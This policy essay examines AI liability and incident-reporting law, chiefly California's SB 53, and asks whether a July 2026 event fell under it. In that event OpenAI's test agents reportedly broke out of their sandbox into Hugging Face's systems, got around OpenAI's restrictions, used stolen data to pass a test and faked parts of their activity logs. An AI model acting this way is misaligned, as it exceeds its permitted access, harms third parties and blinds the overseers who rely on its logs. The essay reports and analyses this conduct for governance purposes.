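Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, addressed this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development. Because courts could not collect damages after a catastrophe, he would have them award punitive damages for the risk earlier, when a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

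To test this, suppose the same flaw also creates a 20 percent chance of a near miss, a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. The firm could never pay for $80 billion of the disaster's damage, and 1 percent of that is $800 million. To make the firm face this sum in advance, a court would have to add $4 billion to the damages for the near miss, since 20 percent of $4 billion is $800 million.

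If the precaution halves the chance of both events, the firm's expected payments fall from about $1 billion to about $500 million. The saving exceeds the precaution's $300 million cost, so on these numbers Weil's idea works and the firm now buys the precaution.

This approach depends on a jury getting close to the right figure, though. The firm buys the precaution only if it expects an award of about $2 billion or more. A jury that underestimated the danger by a factor of ten would add $400 million in damages, and the precaution would save the firm only $145 million. Jurors would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and the developer's own experts would be among the people who know the most about it.

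American law is a further obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If compensation is $50 million, an extra $4 billion is 80 times that amount. Nine times would be $450 million, which is too little to change the firm's decision.

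Some disasters also give no warning. For example, a foreign agency that stole a model's weights might do no visible damage until it caused a disaster. A developer that expected to owe billions in damages for a near miss would have a strong motive to hide it, so the scheme would need to require developers to report accidents.

Compulsory insurance doesn't rely on near misses, and it covers firms too small to pay a large award. With full cover, an insurer that estimated the risk accurately would charge $1 billion for the policy, or $500 million if the firm took the precaution, and the firm would take the precaution. But the firm's assets and cover together would have to total $60 billion. American nuclear power, where insurance has been compulsory since the 1950s, has far less. Operators buy about $500 million of private cover per site and share the cost of a larger accident up to roughly $16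 billion, where Congress capped their liability.

Insurers of AI developers would have no record of past disasters to base prices on. They would probably set premiums by things they could check, such as how well a company guards its model weights or how much compute it used, much as fire insurers ask about sprinklers. Lawmakers would also have to decide, before any harm had happened, which developers must buy insurance, so a scheme built on liability would need its own trigger for that requirement.

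## California's incident rule in 2026 and the triggers proposed since

Weil's damages for near misses would work only if courts heard about the near misses. California has taken a small step in that direction with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required companies that train the largest models to report some accidents to the state. The law combines an artifact trigger with triggers based on harm. A company has to report an event only if it involves a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and is serious enough to be a "critical safety incident".

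In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under California's rule. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a senior official there, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

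### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

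The bill was broader two months before it passed, as a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly shows.

| Event | When it counted in July 2025 | When it counts in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights without permission | Always | If it leads to death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk turns into harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
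| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Always, except in a test meant to provoke this | With the same exception, and only if the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under the final law, only the rule on deception can apply before anybody suffers harm. If an agent acting on its own stole $900 million from a bank without deceiving its developer, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was injured and the loss was under $1 billion. That would still be true if the bank's shares then lost $5 billion in value, because SB 53 doesn't count lost share value as property damage.

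The July 2025 version would probably have covered the Hugging Face event. Loss of control counted if it damaged someone's money or property, and the intrusion caused Hugging Face some loss. A model deceiving its developer counted even without proof of wider risk. The duty applied to all of a covered company's general-purpose models, regardless of how much compute had gone into the ones in the test.

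Legislators narrowed these definitions to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis from September 2025. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of casualties required, but this matters little for reporting because officials would hear about a disaster with 50 or 100 victims anyway.

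### Reading the law clause by clause

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the statute soon after OpenAI's disclosure. They set aside the categories that require harm because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. That left only the clause on deception, and an event has to satisfy every part of it. The same analysis applies in New York and Illinois, whose laws define an incident identically.

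The clause applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents may have done so, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The event must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports their reading. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a closed environment, not trying to make them deceive the company. The exclusion is sensible, because without it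 researchers who set out to provoke deception would have to file a report each time they succeeded.

Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest requirement to meet. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities, and this event did not come close to causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

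Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. In late August the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Companies monitor agents partly through such logs, so faking them comes close to subverting "controls or monitoring", as the statute puts it. Snow had spoken before the report came out. His agency told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

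The dispute therefore depends on the clause on risk, where the state has a better argument than Arnold and Llerena's reading suggests. The definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as possible causes of a disaster, and the agents had done both. A real example of each is about as much evidence of increased risk as anyone will get without a disaster. OpenAI could answer that agents looking for a way to pass a test have shown no tendency towards mass harm.

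A lawyer with all the facts could argue either way about whether an event qualifies, and SB 53 lets the company decide first. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials often need the details a report should provide to tell whether an event shows deception or greater danger. An SB 53 report wouldn't give them many details, since it needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

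Without a legal duty, OpenAI could also decide what outsiders examined. It had noticed irregular activity in May, but the investigators agreed to look at only 18 days in June and July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

### Whether compute kept such events out

The 10²⁶ threshold is a separate obstacle, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed it in December for leaving a Hugging Face incident outside the rules. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents only with frontier models and encourages them to report incidents with smaller ones. If the models in OpenAI's test were below the threshold, the company had no duty to report, however badly the models behaved.

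The evidence suggests that the definition of an incident was the main obstacle in the July event. OpenAI named two models, and Arnold and Llerena treated both as frontier models. Snow's word "threshold" could refer to compute, but his agency's explanation was about the type of incident. The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would change both tests.

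An event has to pass both tests to be reportable, so fixing only one may have no effect. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't make an event reportable if it still failed the clause on catastrophic risk, and broadening the list of incidents wouldn't cover models below the threshold.

SB 53 gives employees a somewhat wider route for reporting than their companies have, because its whistleblower chapter uses its own definitions, which cover every general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, whatever its compute. The company may not retaliate against a safety employee who goes to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, but that danger must still arise from a catastrophic risk.

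### A breach rule that does not wait for harm

By contrast, Article 33 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires a controller to tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible. A breach includes accidental loss as well as unauthorised access. A clinic that emails a list of 400 patients to the wrong address generally has to report it, even if the recipient deletes the message unread.

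Under the GDPR, the duty to report a breach depends on whether the file contained personal data, so the trigger is the artifact. There is an exception for breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but the company has to justify not reporting. Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to report unless the event demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, so doubtful cases are less likely to be reported in California than in Europe.

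The GDPR also lets a company send what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest later. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI incidents, with a simple notice first and a full account once the company has dealt with the emergency. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For the purpose of AI safety, the GDPR would have put any reporting duty for the July event on the wrong company. If the agents reached personal data, Hugging Face would have had to report the breach because it was responsible for the data. OpenAI knew how the models had escaped and whether they might do it again, but it would have had no such duty unless its own systems had also lost personal data. A report required by a personal data rule can disclose a break-in without including anything about the model that carried it out.

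The drawback of a broad trigger is false alarms. Europe's data regulators receive several hundred breach notices a day and can't investigate most of them. California would have a much smaller problem because it has so few frontier developers to oversee. If ten companies each reported one event a week, the state would receive 520 reports a year, which a small office could read in full. SB 53 already exempts these reports from public records requests, so an unnecessary one would do a company little damage.

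The voluntary European code for large AI models also comes closer to a breach rule. It calls for developers to report, within five days, a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is injured.

### What California proposed in November

Governor Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that worked to defeat their companies' security protocols. The order led to a report by the Government Operations Agency. Four experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed the national registry of models.

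Newsom had signed two laws on auditing earlier that month, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to check AI systems for safety, with criteria for choosing them due by May 2027. If a developer hires one and is later sued, the audit is relevant to its liability but doesn't settle the question. From 2029, AB 1405 sets up a register of people who audit AI, with standards for their independence. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so neither would have brought an inspector into OpenAI before July.

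The November recommendations would make such checks compulsory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would probably have done the most about the July event, because an outsider could have asked how safe the test was before the company ran it. SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a company releases a model.

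The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. This power would be of little use without the wider incident reporting in the same recommendations, because an official has to learn of the emergency in time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

Another proposed power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This rule would restrict a use inside the laboratory, and the same model could still write ordinary software without any limit. It wouldn't have covered the July event, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not build a new model. It would also be hard to enforce, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code and officials would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

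Standards for "all AI companies" would end the problem of models that fall just below a threshold, but they would also cover thousands of firms whose products could never do much harm. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The number of false alarms under the new approach will depend on how far the duties shrink for companies with little to test.

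### Triggers based on the company

SB 53 already uses company size. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would therefore break the law by hiding an incident, but would not risk a fine under SB 53.

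Revenue is a fairly good measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance, but a weak proxy for danger. A lab can spend investors' money on training for years before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product to sell.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an entity rule that would avoid this gap. Its trigger would be something like a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how it uses models internally and protects its secrets, and that the compute used to train a single model is an increasingly poor measure of this. Bank supervision is similar in that examiners look at the whole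 bank as well as its loans. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

An entity rule would have covered OpenAI in July regardless of which model did what. It would also have covered a model still in training or one that used little compute. But it only determines which companies have duties. If the legislature had replaced the 10²⁶ compute threshold with a spending test and left the rest of SB 53 unchanged, the July event would still have been tested against the clause on catastrophic risk. An entity rule also wouldn't cover a small group that downloads a strong open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

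The details of an entity test also give companies ways to avoid it. A proposed California ballot measure, *AI Worker Protection*, would cover a company only if the state is its principal location for frontier AI research, or if at least 100 people there work mainly on frontier AI. The company would also have to meet a test of scale. Officials could check staff numbers from payroll records, but a company could move people to another state, or hire fewer and give more of the work to AI agents.

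### Tested ability and combined measures

A law could also attach duties to what a model can do in tests. The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capability" to include conducting or assisting in a cyberattack and escaping the developer's control, and that definition could have served as such a trigger. Legislators merged it into the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the final law, each large developer describes the capability thresholds it uses.

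A threshold based on cyberattack ability would have worked well for the models in the July event, because OpenAI was testing that ability. But the harm began during the test. Duties that start only after a test shows a model is dangerous come too late if the test goes wrong, so a capability trigger also needs basic containment rules that apply before the result is known.

Arnold and Llerena describe how this kind of trigger gives a company an incentive to test less if its duty to report depends on what its own risk assessment finds and the law sets no minimum for that assessment. A compute threshold doesn't have this problem, because a developer's compute total doesn't depend on what its tests find.

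*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining measures and cites the EU's AI Act as an example. Besides compute, the European Commission may consider a model's number of weights, the size of its training data, the cost and energy of training, its test results, and its market reach, one sign of which is having at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model that none of these numerical measures would identify.

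The measure of reach would have missed the unreleased model in the July event, because it had no business users. The model's results on hacking tests would probably have been the clearest warning, although the Commission would have needed OpenAI to share them. A combination of measures catches more than a single number, but it makes it harder for a company to predict whether the law applies. That predictability is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

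### The federal proposal at 10²⁵

Anthropic has backed a federal bill that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would cover start-ups. His objection is reasonable if we consider only the threshold, since a training run of that size costs only about $8 million at the rental rates used earlier, and the price will fall as chips improve.

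The objection is much weaker if the bill also has a company-size test, like SB 53's, or if its duties are light. A start-up that has to report serious incidents but never has one spends almost nothing, whereas an independent audit could take a large part of its budget. A law can set the threshold for reports at 10²⁵ and use a higher revenue figure for audits. Arnold and Llerena make the same argument about incidents, that a broad trigger can work for a light duty while heavier duties suit a narrow trigger.

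A lower compute threshold would help with events like the one in July only if the models involved were excluded from the rule because of their compute. A federal threshold could also change California's. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that serves the law's purposes, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

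### Who can change the definitions

Before SB 53 passed, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general revise yearly, starting in January 2027, which developers the law covers. Even under that provision, covering developers with few resources or well behind the frontier would have required a new law, even if the attorney general found them dangerous.

The lost power would not have fixed the problem exposed in July 2026, because it extended only to which companies the law covered. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, which replaced it, are also limited to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. No agency has a standing duty to review what counts as a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have a narrow power to refine the incident list, because they expect some events to become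 routine and others to prove more important than anyone anticipated.

Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If companies report only what the current definition requires, the summary will contain little evidence that the definition is too narrow. The public can also file reports, which may help when the victim knows about the incident, as Hugging Face did.

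The European Commission has more freedom over its threshold. It can change the 10²⁵ figure or add other indicators through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. American export officials could revise the MTOPS number quickly but were slow to replace the measure itself, so the Commission's power to add indicators matters as much as its power to change the number. The Commission can't use a delegated act to rewrite the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and it may not use its power over the threshold well. The figure was still 10²⁵ in December 2026.

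State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the one Newsom vetoed in 2024, *SB 1047*, would have covered the July event. It would have required annual independent audits from 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. But an incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have argued over that much as they did over SB 53. The bill also applied only above 10²⁶ operations, and neither law would have covered a model below that threshold.

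Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses explains that a California bill usually takes effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent. Without such a vote, a new definition of a reportable incident would probably not take effect until January 2028.
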